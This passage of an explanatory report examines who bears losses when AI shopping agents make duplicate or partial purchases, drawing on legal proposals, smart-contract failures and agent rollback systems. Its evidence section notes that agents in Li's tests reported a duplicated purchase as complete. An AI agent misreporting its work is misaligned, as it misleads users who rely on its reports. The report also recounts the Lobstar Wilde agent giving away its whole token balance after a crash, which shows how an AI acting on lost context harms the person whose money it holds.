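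AB 316 also covers people who use AI, not only the companies that build it. If the ticket seller sued Maya, she would be barred from blaming her agent's autonomy. The law therefore keeps the loss among humans and companies but doesn't decide which of them bears it. That question may become more pressing, because the Trump administration has embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) predicts that this will lead to conflicts over who pays.

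### Whether the merchant should share the loss

Maya has one argument against the ticket seller under existing law. A buyer who backs out of a contract owes the seller its loss, which can be less than the price. Suppose she gives up the second ticket three weeks before the conference. If the conference sells out, the seller can resell her seat and loses almost nothing. If 40 seats are empty on the day, the seller has lost a sale and can claim nearly the whole $380. A buyer who has already paid can sometimes recover the difference between the price and the seller's loss, but a reasonable no-refund term may let the seller keep the money.

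No statute or decided case appears to make a merchant share a loss because its system made a duplicate transaction hard to prevent, for example by accepting no idempotency key or offering no order lookup. What follows is therefore an argument about whether the merchant should pay, rather than a statement of existing law.

The closest existing rules cover security procedures for bank wires and electronic contracts. Each can relieve the sender of the consequences of an error that the receiver would have caught by following the agreed procedure. A court or legislature could extend that idea to a seller that takes orders from agents without a way to recognise a repeated order. However, both rules apply only if the parties have agreed to a procedure. A merchant can avoid them by never agreeing to one, so the least careful sellers are currently the most protected from loss.

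Merchants can fairly reply that many of them never asked for agents. In a letter to Perplexity about its Comet shopping agents, Amazon (2025) argued that agents must operate transparently so that services can monitor and restrict them. If an agent poses as a person using a browser, the seller can hardly be at fault for treating it as one. A new duty would also be hard to justify for a small theatre that sells tickets through an old website.

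The argument is strongest against a seller that opened a checkout for agents but left out idempotency keys, and weakest against one that tried to keep agents out. It would fail if the missing feature made no difference. Maya's agent reordered without checking for an earlier order, so she has little basis to complain that the seller offered no lookup.

### The proposals

The loss must fall on a user, developer, platform or other legal person, according to an analysis by the firm Gamma Law reported in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026). Several people have proposed ways to decide which of them should bear it.

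Wagman wants a rule agreed before anything goes wrong. One option is to assign the loss to whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. This would follow the card industry's liability shift, which made whichever party hadn't adopted chip cards bear certain losses from counterfeit cards. Knowing who bears a risk also makes it possible to price and insure it. In the earlier illustration, a rate of one late commit per 10,000 orders led to about one duplicate per 18,000. At $380 each, those duplicates cost about two cents per order, which a provider could add to its fees.

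The chip rule worked partly because it was easy to tell whether a shop's terminal read chips. An idempotency key would provide a similarly clear test, and card networks could impose the requirement on every merchant that accepts agents' payment tokens. Deciding afterwards who could most easily have prevented the loss is much harder. Maya could have added a sentence to her instruction, and the provider could have changed its software once for all its users, so each will say the other's precaution was easier.

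On the panel that PYMNTS covered in November, a New York enforcement attorney argued for a simpler rule, under which AI providers bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. This would put the loss on the only party that can repair the software, but it works well only when the instructions are clear. "Get me a conference ticket" probably means one ticket, though Maya didn't say so, and providers would have a reason to demand long, defensive instructions from everyone. The rule would also leave users with losses caused by software that does as it is told. Gamma Law gives the example of an agent told to cut transaction costs that routes a payment through an intermediary and exposes its user to regulatory trouble.

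Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, calls the companies that build agents "shadow principals" because they exert persistent but largely hidden influence over what an agent does while it appears to act only for its user. Lee argues that agency law currently lacks the tools to deal with them and should adapt. Maya's retry fits this description well, since she chose the budget but someone at the provider chose what happens after a timeout.

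A provider could answer that even if it had influence, it had no interest in the deal. It didn't want a conference ticket and gained nothing from the sale, and a principal is normally the person for whom the deal is made. That answer would be much weaker if providers took commissions from merchants. OpenAI takes no cut of Wallet purchases at launch, but Wagman expects business models to change and wants an enforceable duty of loyalty before they do.

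Bridget McCormack and David Hoffman focus more on who decides these disputes than on who pays. In a paper summarised in AAA-ICDR's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?*, they warn that unless the organisations building agentic commerce help create the legal infrastructure first, courts will settle disputes one at a time with doctrines designed for humans, at high cost and with unpredictable results. McCormack runs the AAA-ICDR, which provides arbitration, so she has a professional interest in private solutions. Wagman makes the best objection, which is that private standards are "structurally weak on liability" because every company involved in setting them would prefer that someone else bear the loss, and Maya has no part in setting them.

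The European Law Institute approaches the problem through consumer law. Its model rules, adopted on April 15, 2025, aim to give consumers' use of digital assistants a clear legal framework (European Law Institute, *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants*, 2025). Rodriguez de las Heras (2025), one of the rules' reporters, has also presented guiding principles for automated decisions. These principles allocate risks to the "operator" and require decisions to be traceable. That allocation favours Maya if the operator is the company that runs the agent, but may not if it is whoever puts the agent to use. The Institute's rules bind nobody until a legislature adopts them or companies write them into contracts. The draft business terms discussed earlier belong to a follow-up project that also covers consumer contracts and runs until March 2027.

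Other arguments favor leaving the loss with the user. Maya chose to delegate, chose this agent and enjoys the time it saves. Only she knew that the flight was useless without a room, and she could have said so or insisted on a refundable fare. Making the user pay is an easy rule to apply, and it lets merchants sell without investigating every order. It also keeps careful users from paying higher fees to cover the losses of careless ones.

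This argument is persuasive for choices a user can see and control, but much less so for a retry that happens inside the software in a few seconds, especially when the agent then reports success. Maya can't take precautions against something she can't observe, and she can't easily shop for a more reliable agent if no provider publishes its duplicate rate. It seems sensible to separate losses caused by what she asked for from losses caused by how the software carried it out.

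### Which records decide a dispute

Any such line requires evidence of what happened, and Maya holds little of it.

| Record | Who holds it | What it can help establish |
|---|---|---|
| Her instruction | Maya and the provider | Whether the agent went beyond it |
| Approval of the purchase | The wallet company | How many tickets she approved, and at what price |
| The agent's log | The provider | Whether it checked first, whether it sent a key, and whether the model or a library resent the order |
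| Order log | The ticket seller | When each order arrived and took effect, with which key and attendee name |
| Card statement | Maya and the card issuer | That there were two charges, but not why |

The most important evidence is the provider's log and the merchant's log, and the user needs both. If the provider's log shows one order and the merchant's shows two with the same idempotency key, the duplicate probably came from a queue or a software library, and the merchant should have caught it if it had promised to honour keys. If both logs show two orders with different keys, the fault is on the agent's side. The agent's own summary is the weakest evidence, because agents in Li's tests often reported a duplicated purchase as complete.

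A signed mandate would strengthen the first two rows of the table. But as Wagman points out, a signature can prove what the user authorised without proving that the agent interpreted it correctly or acted in the user's interest. McCormack and Hoffman also count a trustworthy commercial record as one of the unsolved problems.

The person making a claim normally has to prove it, which favours whoever holds the logs. In a lawsuit, Maya could demand the relevant logs, but small claims courts and arbitrators usually allow less disclosure. The EU directive handles this better, though only for the kinds of damage it covers. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume that the product was defective if it doesn't. Maya should immediately save her instruction and the agent's report, and ask the provider and the seller in writing to preserve their logs.

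### Dividing Maya's $1,380

The table applies two of the proposals to the worst case, where she can't travel and nobody gives a refund. It assumes that the seller accepted keys and her agent didn't send one. The allocations are inferences, since neither proposal lists who pays for what.

| Loss | Cheapest preventer pays (Wagman) | Provider pays if the agent exceeded its instructions (New York attorney) |
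|---|---|---|
| Flight, $620 | Provider | Maya |
| Ticket she wanted, $380 | Provider | Maya |
| Duplicate ticket, $380 | Provider | Provider |
| Maya's share | $0 | $1,000 |
| Provider's share | $1,380 | $380 |

If the seller had accepted no keys, a rule modelled on the chip-card liability shift would make the seller bear the loss from the duplicate, and the provider would bear the remaining $1,000. Under the attorney's rule, the provider would still bear $380, because that rule depends on the instruction and not on the seller's system.

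The two proposals differ by $1,000, and who bears that amount depends on who should have planned for the hotel. The agent bought a flight and a ticket that Maya had asked for, at prices she had allowed, so it didn't exceed its instructions. But it could have searched for a room before spending anything, and a provider can build in that check once for every user. An arbiter who thought it easier for Maya to write "find a room first" would make her bear the $1,000, even under Wagman's test.

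If she had found the $480 room, the provider would owe $380 under either proposal, and the proposals would differ only over the extra $30. Under OpenAI's current terms, after a year of $20 monthly payments, she could recover at most $240 from the provider, and only if she won her claim.

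## What smart contracts show about all-or-nothing execution

If Maya's three purchases had taken effect together or not at all, nobody would have to divide her loss. Separate companies rarely arrange that, but blockchain programs do it routinely, even between parties who don't trust each other. The failures of these programs show how much all-or-nothing execution would help someone like Maya.

A blockchain is a shared record that many independent computers maintain and only add to. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that can hold and send digital money. The best-known network for smart contracts is Ethereum, whose currency is ether. All of Ethereum's computers run the same program on the same input and agree on the result, so users don't have to trust any one company to run the program.

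### How a transaction reverts

A user runs a smart contract by sending the network a transaction. That contract may call a second one, which may call a third. Any of them can raise an exception, meaning that it stops with an error. If every contract passes the error up to the one that called it, the network reverts the whole transaction, including any payments, as Atzei, Bartoletti and Cimoli explain in *A survey of attacks on Ethereum smart contracts*. The user loses only the fee for running the transaction.

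Suppose the airline, the ticket seller and a hotel all sold through contracts on Ethereum, and Maya's agent sent one transaction to a "trip" contract:

1. The trip contract pays the airline's contract $620 and receives a seat.
2. It pays the ticket seller's contract $380 and receives a ticket.
3. It asks the hotel's contract for a room at $450 or less. There is none, so the hotel's contract raises an exception.

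The exception passes up to the trip contract, which also stops, and the network discards the first two steps. A database rolls back a failed transaction in the same way, but this rollback covers three companies.

All-or-nothing execution works only if an error passes all the way up the chain of calls. In Solidity, the main language for Ethereum contracts, errors normally "bubble up" automatically, according to documentation that RareSkills quotes. But some basic commands, including the `send` command for payments, just return "false" when they fail, and the calling contract continues unless its programmer wrote a check. If the trip contract used such a command to call the hotel, and the call failed without a check, Maya would get a flight and a ticket but no room, and the network would record the transaction as a success.

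A programmer can also stop an error from spreading. Solidity's *Expressions and Control Structures* describes a "try/catch" statement that lets a contract handle a failed call to another contract, so the trip contract could try a second hotel if the first booking failed.

### King of the Ether: a failure that nobody checked

King of the Ether Throne was a game on Ethereum in which players paid to become monarch. Each newcomer paid more than the last, and the contract passed most of the payment to the monarch they replaced.

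In early 2016, some of these payments failed. Computation on Ethereum uses "gas", which the sender pays for. *King of the Ether Hack* (Major Tom, 2018) explains that the contract attached only 2,300 units of gas to each payment. That was enough to pay an ordinary account, but some players used wallets that were themselves smart contracts and needed more gas to accept money. When such a wallet ran out of gas, the ether went back to the game. The contract didn't check for this, so it crowned the newcomer anyway, and the old monarch lost the throne without being paid.

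Hacking Distributed's *Scanning Live Ethereum Contracts for the "Unchecked-Send" Bug* (2016) reported that 200 ether, then worth more than $2,000, failed to reach its owner. The developer was able to release it using a function meant for something else. A less honest developer could have used the same function to steal it.

The mistake was common. Of 1,618 compiled contracts that used `send`, 1,498 showed no sign of either recommended precaution. Not all of them were necessarily vulnerable, because a failed payment is sometimes harmless. When the researchers read the source code of 36 other contracts that seemed to lack both precautions, they confirmed the fault in 32.

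Reverting the whole transaction if the payment fails would fix this, but it would also let one player freeze the game. Atzei and colleagues show that a player could take the throne with a contract that refuses all payments, so every later attempt to replace that player would revert. In an all-or-nothing transaction, anyone whose step has to succeed can block everyone else.

### The DAO: a theft in which every step succeeded

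The DAO, an investment fund run by a smart contract, raised about $150 million in 2016. On June 17 of that year, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin announced in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* (2016) that an attacker was draining the fund by collecting the same ether many times within a single transaction.

The contract paid people before it updated its record of what they were owed. Suppose the attacker was entitled to 10 ether:

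1. The attacker's contract asks for its 10 ether.
2. The DAO checks its records, finds a credit of 10 and sends the money.
3. The arrival of the money automatically runs a function in the attacker's contract, which asks for 10 ether again.
4. The DAO hasn't yet reached the line that reduces the credit, so it finds 10 and pays again.
5. After 30 rounds the attacker has 300 ether. Only then does the DAO set the credit to zero.

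Daian (2016) estimated in *Analysis of the DAO exploit* that each transaction multiplied the attacker's money about 30 times. The attacker moved the credit to a second account before it went to zero, then used it again.

All-or-nothing execution didn't prevent the theft because no step failed, so the network completed the whole transaction. The DAO should have reduced the credit before paying. That order is safe on a blockchain because the credit is restored if the payment fails and the contract reverts. A seller makes much the same mistake as the DAO if it checks an idempotency key but records it only after issuing the ticket.

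The attacker took about $60 million. A computer scientist who had warned of the fund's flaws recalled in Fortune (2026) that the attacker's wallet held 5% of all ether and that another 10% was still at risk. Those percentages imply that the attacker had a third of the fund. The dollar figures suggest 40% ($60 million of $150 million), probably because the $150 million is based on the lower price of ether when investors bought in.

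The investors got their money back because the DAO's rules delayed the attacker's payout. The attacker had moved the ether into a new fund that, according to Daian, couldn't pay out for 27 days. In July 2016, most of the network adopted new software that moved the ether to a contract from which investors could reclaim it. Some members refused, on the principle that "code is law", and kept running the original chain, where the attacker's withdrawals still stand.

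So people can undo a confirmed result if enough of the network agrees to change the record. They did this for a fund that held about 15% of all ether, but they probably wouldn't for an amount as small as Maya's $380.

### Akutars: a condition that could never come true

Akutars was a collection of NFTs, digital tokens that each stand for a unique item. Its creators sold them on April 22, 2022, in an auction with a falling price. Everyone paid the final, lowest price, so the contract owed refunds to people who had bid more. *Akutar NFT Auction post mortem*, by calvwang9, describes two serious faults in the contract.

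The contract sent refunds in a loop, and reverted if any payment failed. One bidder used a contract that refused its refund, which blocked the refunds of everyone behind it in the queue. The bidder wanted to draw attention to the fault, and removed the block once the team acknowledged it. (BlockSec's *How Akutar NFT Loses $34,000,000 USD* (2022), written the next day, says that nobody had exploited this fault, but Beosin's *$34M Locked Due to Contract Vulnerabilities in Akutar* agrees that someone had demonstrated it on the blockchain.)

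The second fault did the lasting damage. The creators could withdraw the proceeds only after the contract had paid all the refunds, which was a sensible way to protect bidders. To test this, the contract compared two numbers:

- the number of bidders it had dealt with, which could reach 3,669 at most, according to Beosin
- the number of NFTs that people had bid for, which was 5,495

People could buy up to three NFTs each, so the count of refunded buyers could never catch up with the count of NFTs. The refunds finished, but the contract still treated them as unfinished, and 11,539.5 ether, worth about $34 million, was permanently locked in it. That is 2.1 ether for each of the 5,495 NFTs, so it looks like the entire proceeds of the sale. CoinGape quoted the project as saying that it hadn't yet issued separate refunds of 0.5 ether per bid to holders of a special pass.

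Until the auction closed, someone could have rescued the money by placing bids for zero NFTs, which the contract accepted. Each such bid from a new wallet would have raised the count of bidders by one without changing the count of NFTs. By Beosin's figures, 1,826 of these bids would have been enough. An observer told Fortune (2022) that everyone would also have got their money back if refunds had stayed blocked for three days.

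Every attempt to withdraw the proceeds now fails and reverts. Reverting restores the contract to its state before the attempt, which doesn't help if the money was already stuck. A contract that holds money until a condition is met therefore needs another way to release it, such as letting the payers reclaim it after a set date.

### An AI agent that gave away its wallet

An AI agent can also lose money in a transaction that executes without error. In February 2026, Nik Pash, who worked at OpenAI, gave an agent named Lobstar Wilde a wallet with $50,000 in SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain. Chloe (2026), in *"Uncle was pinched by a lobster" tricked out of 440,000 dollars*, reported that three days later the agent sent a stranger 52,439,283 tokens of a cryptocurrency named after it, worth about $440,000 on paper.

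The stranger had asked for 4 SOL, about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus. Pash's own account, *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend* (pashpashpash), says the agent bought about $300 of the tokens to give away, then checked its balance. It found 52 million tokens, mistook them all for the ones it had just bought, and sent them. Most were a gift from the token's creator and had been in the wallet for days. The agent no longer knew this because its software had crashed. According to SolanaFloor, the restarted agent still had its identity files and long-term notes but had lost the recent conversation, including what it knew about its balance.

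Chloe also gives a rival explanation, that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens and put the decimal point in the wrong place. This doesn't fit the figures very well, because at the price that made the whole transfer worth $440,000, 52,439 tokens were worth about $440, not $320. Pash's version also explains why the agent sent its entire balance. But it is still the account of a creator whose project gained from the attention, since the token's price rose afterwards.

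The agent could have avoided the loss by checking its balance before the purchase as well as after. The blockchain did not revert the transfer, because the wallet held the tokens and the agent had permission to send them. The recipient reportedly got only about $40,000 for them, because selling so many at once drove the price down. Even a willing recipient might therefore have struggled to repay the loss.

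### Swaps between two blockchains

A revert affects only one blockchain. Suppose Maya's money is on chain A and the conference issues its tickets on chain B. Neither chain can undo a step on the other, so whoever sends first, Maya or the seller, may get nothing in return.

A hashed time-lock swap gets around this with a secret and two deadlines. It relies on a hash function, which turns any input into a short code that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse.

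1. Maya's agent picks a random secret and computes its hash.
2. It locks $380 in a contract on chain A. The seller can take the money by presenting the secret within 48 hours. After that, Maya can take it back.
3. The seller checks this contract and copies the hash. It then locks a ticket on chain B, which Maya can take by presenting the secret within 24 hours. After that, the seller can take the ticket back.
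4. Maya's agent presents the secret on chain B and receives the ticket. This makes the secret public.
5. The seller reads the secret and uses it on chain A to collect the $380.

If Maya's agent never reveals the secret, both sides get their property back. The deadline for collecting the money has to be later than the deadline for taking the ticket, because Maya's agent might take the ticket at the last minute and the seller would then need time to collect.

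| What happens | Maya ends up with | The seller ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| Both act in time | The ticket | $380 |
| Maya's agent never reveals the secret | $380 | The ticket |
| The agent takes the ticket, but the seller misses the 48-hour deadline | The ticket and $380 | Nothing |
| The agent reveals the secret, but its claim takes effect after 24 hours | Nothing | The ticket and $380 |

The last row shows a late commit. The agent sends its claim at 23 hours and 50 minutes, but chain B is busy and the claim waits in a queue past the deadline. The seller takes the ticket back. The secret is visible in the queue, so the seller can also collect the money.

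Maurice Herlihy, a computer scientist, proved in *Atomic Cross-Chain Swaps* (2018) that nobody who follows the rules of such a swap ends up worse off, whatever the others do. But the rules include deadlines, and the proof assumes a known limit on how long the chains take to process a transaction. Li's proof about retries depended on there being no such limit. A swap therefore gives each side a way to protect itself, provided that its software stays online and the network isn't too slow, but it isn't all-or-nothing in the way that a single transaction is.

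The swap also favours whoever holds the secret. While the seller's ticket stays locked, Maya's agent can wait most of a day to see whether tickets get cheaper, and abandon the swap if they do.

### When code is the contract

Despite the name, a smart contract isn't necessarily a contract in law. Code can contain the terms of an agreement, or merely carry out terms that the parties agreed elsewhere. UNCITRAL's Model Law on Automated Contracting covers both uses, since article 2 applies it to systems that form contracts and systems that perform them. Under article 6, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because its terms are in computer code, or because they depend on outside information that keeps changing, such as a market price. The parties can still raise other objections, such as fraud or mistake.

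The difference matters most when the code has a fault. If the Akutars buyers had a written agreement to pay the creators, the code failed to carry it out. But if the code was the whole agreement, someone could argue that the buyers had agreed to lock their money away forever. The DAO's terms came close to this position by providing that no other document could add to or change what was in the code, and on that view the attacker only did what the contract allowed.

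English law probably wouldn't accept such an argument so easily. In *Smart Legal Contracts* (2021), the Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises on law reform, concluded that existing law could handle smart legal contracts without a new statute. It distinguished contracts written in ordinary language but performed by code, contracts written wholly in code, and hybrids. To interpret a term in code, it proposed asking what a reasonable person who understands code would take the term to mean, which can differ from what the code does when it runs. A reasonable programmer reading the DAO's withdrawal function would surely have taken it to mean that investors could withdraw their share only once.

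A party who wins that argument still has to recover the money. A court can't delete a confirmed transfer, but it can order the recipient to send the money back in a second transfer, as the Commission noted. This works only if the court can identify the recipient and the recipient still has the money. The DAO's attacker was anonymous, and the creators of Akutars can't release the ether even if a court orders them to. Quoine, by contrast, could reverse its customers' trades itself because it ran the exchange and kept the accounts.

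A court might instead order the people who maintain a blockchain's software to change it, as Ethereum's developers did for the DAO. In *Tulip Trading v. van der Laan* (2023), a company said that hackers had cut off its access to a fortune in bitcoin and that Bitcoin's developers had a duty to restore that access. The English Court of Appeal held that the claim was arguable and could go to trial. The trial never took place, so whether developers owe such a duty remains undecided. The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 settles a narrower question, confirming that a digital asset can be property even if it fits neither of the law's two traditional categories. This makes it easier to claim a token from whoever holds it.

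### Maya's trip as a single transaction

If Maya's agent had bought everything through the trip contract, the contract would have cancelled the flight and the ticket because the hotels were full, and she would have lost only the network fee. She would probably have no contract with anyone, so she wouldn't need to argue about mistake or dispute a charge. The same would have happened if a room had sold out a second before the agent tried to book it. If a hotel had a room at $480, she could have decided whether to raise her limit before buying anything.

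It would also have made the retry safer, because every Ethereum transaction carries a sequence number and the network accepts each number from an account only once. An agent that gets no response can resend the same signed transaction, and the number works like an idempotency key. If the agent instead signs a new transaction with a new number, it could buy the whole trip twice. But a wallet holding $1,500 would have only $50 left after a $1,450 trip, so the second purchase would revert.

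But airlines and hotels rarely sell in a way that allows this. An airline checks its own reservation system to decide who may board, so a token on a blockchain would be only a promise of a seat unless the airline treated the blockchain as its official record. For the three bookings to succeed or fail together, all three sellers would have to do so on the same chain.

A smart contract can't request a seat from the airline's system partway through a transaction, either. Every computer on the network has to get the same result from the same input, and a reservation system might return a different response to each of them. Instead, an outside service puts the airline's response on the blockchain in a separate transaction. The airline's system and the blockchain then commit at different times, so Maya can still be left with a half-completed transaction.

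Sellers also have reasons not to take part. An airline may want to screen a payment for fraud or correct a mistaken price, which is hard if the sale is final within seconds. If Maya paid in digital currency, she would usually have no card issuer or billing-error process to turn to. The transaction would also cover only the purchases, so if the airline cancelled the flight a week later, she would still have a ticket and a room she couldn't use.

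She may not need a blockchain to get most of the benefit. A travel company that already controlled the seats, tickets and rooms could sell her all three in one ordinary database transaction, and refuse the sale if any had run out.

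## Undoing completed steps

Most agents buy from companies that don't share a blockchain or database. If an agent makes three purchases and the third fails, the first two remain in effect, and the agent can only offset them with further transactions, such as cancellations and refunds. How much money this recovers depends on the order of the purchases, how soon the agent notices the failure, and what each seller allows.

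### The saga

The standard method for undoing completed steps comes from database research. A long transaction locks the records it uses, so shorter transactions that need them have to wait. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting the long transaction into a sequence of smaller ones that commit separately, each with a compensating transaction that offsets it. Either the whole sequence completes, or the system runs the compensating transactions "to amend a partial execution".

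If the steps are T1, T2 and T3, their compensations are C1, C2 and C3. For Maya's trip they would be:

| Step | Compensation |
|---|---|
| T1: buy the flight | C1: cancel the flight |
| T2: buy the conference ticket | C2: get a refund for the ticket |
| T3: book the room | C3: cancel the room |

When T3 fails, the full sequence is T1, T2, C2, C1. The system doesn't need C3, because T3 had no effect.

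A saga runs compensations in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. If Maya's agent had bought a seat upgrade after booking the flight, it should cancel the upgrade first, since the airline may be unable to refund an upgrade on a booking that no longer exists.

Maya's purchases don't depend on one another, so meeting deadlines matters more than undoing the purchases in reverse order. C2 may require writing to customer service and waiting two days for a reply. If the agent waits for that reply before starting C1, it may miss the airline's cancellation deadline, so it should cancel the flight first.

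To "amend" a transaction guarantees less than to roll it back, because other people can see each step as soon as it commits. Between the booking (T1) and its cancellation (C1), the airline showed Maya's seat as sold, and another traveller may have booked elsewhere.

### What makes a step reversible

A step is reversible if the agent can later offset it at no cost, as when a hotel allows free cancellation. It is partly reversible if offsetting it costs something, such as a fee. It is irreversible if the agent cannot offset it at all, as with a sent email or a conference ticket whose seller never gives refunds.

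Time can change the category. A room may be free to cancel until three days before arrival and impossible to cancel afterwards. A "nonrefundable" flight may be fully refundable on the day of purchase. US Department of Transportation rules require airlines either to hold a reservation at the quoted fare for 24 hours without payment, or to let the customer cancel within 24 hours without penalty. The rule has several conditions:

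- The customer must book at least a week before departure.
- The flight must be to, from or within the United States.
- The customer must book directly with the airline. Travel agencies and booking sites set their own policies.
- The airline chooses which of the two options to offer. If it offers free holds, it doesn't have to refund a ticket that the customer bought outright.

Maya's agent bought her flight from the airline three weeks before the conference. If the flight meets the second condition and the airline offers cancellation, she could have cancelled within 24 hours and recovered her $620. She wouldn't have needed a reason, so it wouldn't have mattered that not having a room gives her no argument in contract law or in a card dispute. But the 24 hours start when the agent makes the reservation, so if the agent reports success and Maya discovers two days later that she has no room,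 her right to cancel for a refund has expired.

An agent could check whether a step is reversible before taking it. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a person first records how each of the agent's tools can be undone. Before the agent acts, the system looks for a sequence of steps that would undo the action, and scores each step from 0 to 1. A step that restores things exactly scores up to 1, one that involves a loss such as a fee scores less, and an irreversible action scores 0. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the system blocks the action if that score is below 0.80.

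Kang and colleagues tested this with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. The average task score rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. On the airline tasks, the check raised scores for the four weaker models and lowered them for the two stronger ones. Qwen3.5-27B's score, for example, fell from 0.66 to 0.54. One likely reason is that some tasks require an irreversible step. Maya wants to attend the conference, and an agent that refuses to buy a nonrefundable ticket can't get her there. Delaying such steps makes more sense than forbidding them.

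### Choosing the order

Suppose the ticket seller gives no refunds and the airline lets Maya cancel within 24 hours. The table compares the order her agent used with one that starts with the room.

| Order | What the agent has bought when it finds no room | Loss if it cancels within 24 hours | Loss if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight, ticket, room | A flight and two tickets, $1,380 | $760 | $1,380 |
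| Room, flight, ticket | Nothing | $0 | $0 |

If a room had been available, though, the better order wouldn't have prevented the duplicate ticket.

A general rule follows from comparing any two neighbouring steps, A and B. Let *p* be the chance that a step fails, and *L* the cost of undoing it after it has succeeded. If the agent does A first, it wastes *L*(A) whenever A succeeds and B then fails. The expected waste is:

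(1 − *p*(A)) × *p*(B) × *L*(A)

If it does B first, the expected waste is:

(1 − *p*(B)) × *p*(A) × *L*(B)

Swapping A and B doesn't change the expected cost of undoing any other step, provided that failures are independent. Dividing both expressions by *p*(A) × *p*(B) shows that A should come first if it has the lower value of:

*L* × (1 − *p*) / *p*

The agent should start with steps that are easy to undo or likely to fail, and finish with those that are hard to undo and rarely fail.

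For an illustration, suppose the room has free cancellation and that the chance of failure is 20% for the room, 5% for the ticket and 2% for the flight. These figures are invented, and they leave out duplicates. Maya's expected loss would be:

| Order | If she can cancel the flight | If she can't |
|---|---|---|
| Flight, ticket, room | $71 | $217 |
| Room, flight, ticket | $0 | $24 |
| Room, ticket, flight | $6 | $6 |

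The room comes first whether or not the cancellation right applies. If it applies, the flight costs nothing to undo, so it should come before the ticket. Otherwise, the ticket should come before the flight. The ticket then has the lower score (7,220 against 30,380) because it is cheaper to lose and more likely to be unavailable.

If the airline offers free holds instead, the agent can reserve the room, hold the flight, buy the ticket and then pay for the flight. After the irreversible step, only steps that are nearly certain to succeed should remain. Paying for a held fare usually qualifies, as long as the agent does it before the hold expires.

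These protections can cost money. If a hotel charged $480 for a room with free cancellation and $450 for one without, Maya's limit would rule out the safer choice. If two steps are irreversible and either might fail, the agent can't remove the risk by reordering them.

### Systems that compensate afterwards

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) is one of several systems that apply these ideas to AI agents. It adapts the saga directly, pairing each operation with a compensation and recording which operations depend on which. It keeps these records outside the model's conversation because models can forget earlier steps in a long task. If a flight booking fails, the system cancels the related hotel and train bookings. Its stated aim is either a completed task or a "coherently compensated return to the original state", though no system can guarantee the second if a seller keeps a fee.

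SagaLLM relies on a model to find the compensation for each operation. In *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) consider this a weakness, because the model may invent a compensation or give it the wrong inputs. In RAC, software around the agent logs every call. If a call fails, RAC retries when the error looks temporary, then asks a model for an alternative. If neither works, it goes back through the log and compensates each completed step. Developers can specify in advance which tool compensates for which, for example by labelling a "book flight" tool with the name of the "cancel flight" tool. RAC asks a model to find the compensating tool only if nobody has specified one, though it did so in most of the tests.

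Perera and colleagues compared RAC and SagaLLM, mainly using Gemini 2.5 Flash. On simulated customer service tasks the two were about equal, each succeeding in at least 97% of runs. They differed slightly on a group booking task, where the agent had to book flights for three people. The third booking always failed, so the agent had to cancel the first two. RAC did this in two of three runs, SagaLLM in one, and ordinary agents in none. With GPT-5.4, a stronger model, every system failed all three runs.

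Three runs are too few to rank the systems. SagaLLM's published code also didn't run properly, so Perera and colleagues tested a version they had repaired. Even so, a more capable model didn't solve a problem as simple to state as "cancel the first two".

An agent can also carry out far more compensations than necessary. In another test, the agent had to schedule jobs on machines that had broken down permanently. With its usual limits removed, SagaLLM replanned ten times, used five million tokens and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before giving up. That did no harm in a simulation, but a real hotel might charge a fee for each cancellation.

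RAC would have had trouble with Maya's trip. The hotel site answered correctly when it reported no rooms, so RAC would start compensating only if a developer had configured it to treat that answer as a failure. If RAC classed the ticket timeout as temporary, it would retry, and could buy the second ticket itself. To cancel an order, it also needs details from the seller's reply, such as a confirmation number, and it wouldn't have them if that reply was lost.

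If RAC finds no compensating action for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. This is reasonable for a command that prints text on a screen, the example Perera and colleagues give, but not for buying a nonrefundable ticket. The system could report a complete rollback even though Maya had lost $380.

### Systems that delay the commitment

Other designs hold a step back until the rest of the task is ready. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car, then sends a confirmation email. The flight is refundable, the hotel charges a cancellation fee, and nobody can unsend the email. Atomix makes the reservations immediately and cancels them if the task fails. It queues the email, tells the agent that the email is queued, and sends it only after the agent has finished adding steps and any earlier work on the same bookings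 has settled. Waiting for earlier work to settle prevents two agents from changing the same booking based on outdated information.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested Atomix on simulated retail tasks with GPT-4.1, giving every call a 30% chance of a fault. Atomix completed 57% of the tasks without leaving duplicates or other unwanted leftover effects. Restoring a saved checkpoint and replaying the remaining steps did about as well, at 53%, while the other methods scored 7% or less.

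Delaying irreversible steps made a clearer difference in a test with emails. In 500 trials where the task failed, the agent's message should not have gone out. Ordinary saga compensation let 400 of these messages through, checkpoint replay 200, and Atomix none. Atomix also delivered all 500 messages in a matching set of trials where the task succeeded. Two older methods did equally well in both sets of trials but needed more code for each tool. The protection depends on correct labelling of the tools. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled the email as reversible, 300 of the 500 unwanted messages went out.

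Atomix can't guarantee that two irreversible purchases will either both go through or both fail. If Maya's flight and ticket were both nonrefundable, it would hold both orders and then release them one after the other, so the second could fail after the first had gone through. Atomix would then stop and record what had happened, but this wouldn't return any money. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that only cooperation from the sellers can remove this risk.

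*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) delays all outside effects, not just the irreversible ones. Changes to files go into a temporary copy, and messages and requests to other services wait in an outbox. Cordon then checks the whole task before it releases anything, so it can catch problems that no single step reveals, such as an agent that reads a password in a log, summarises the log and posts the summary to a group chat.

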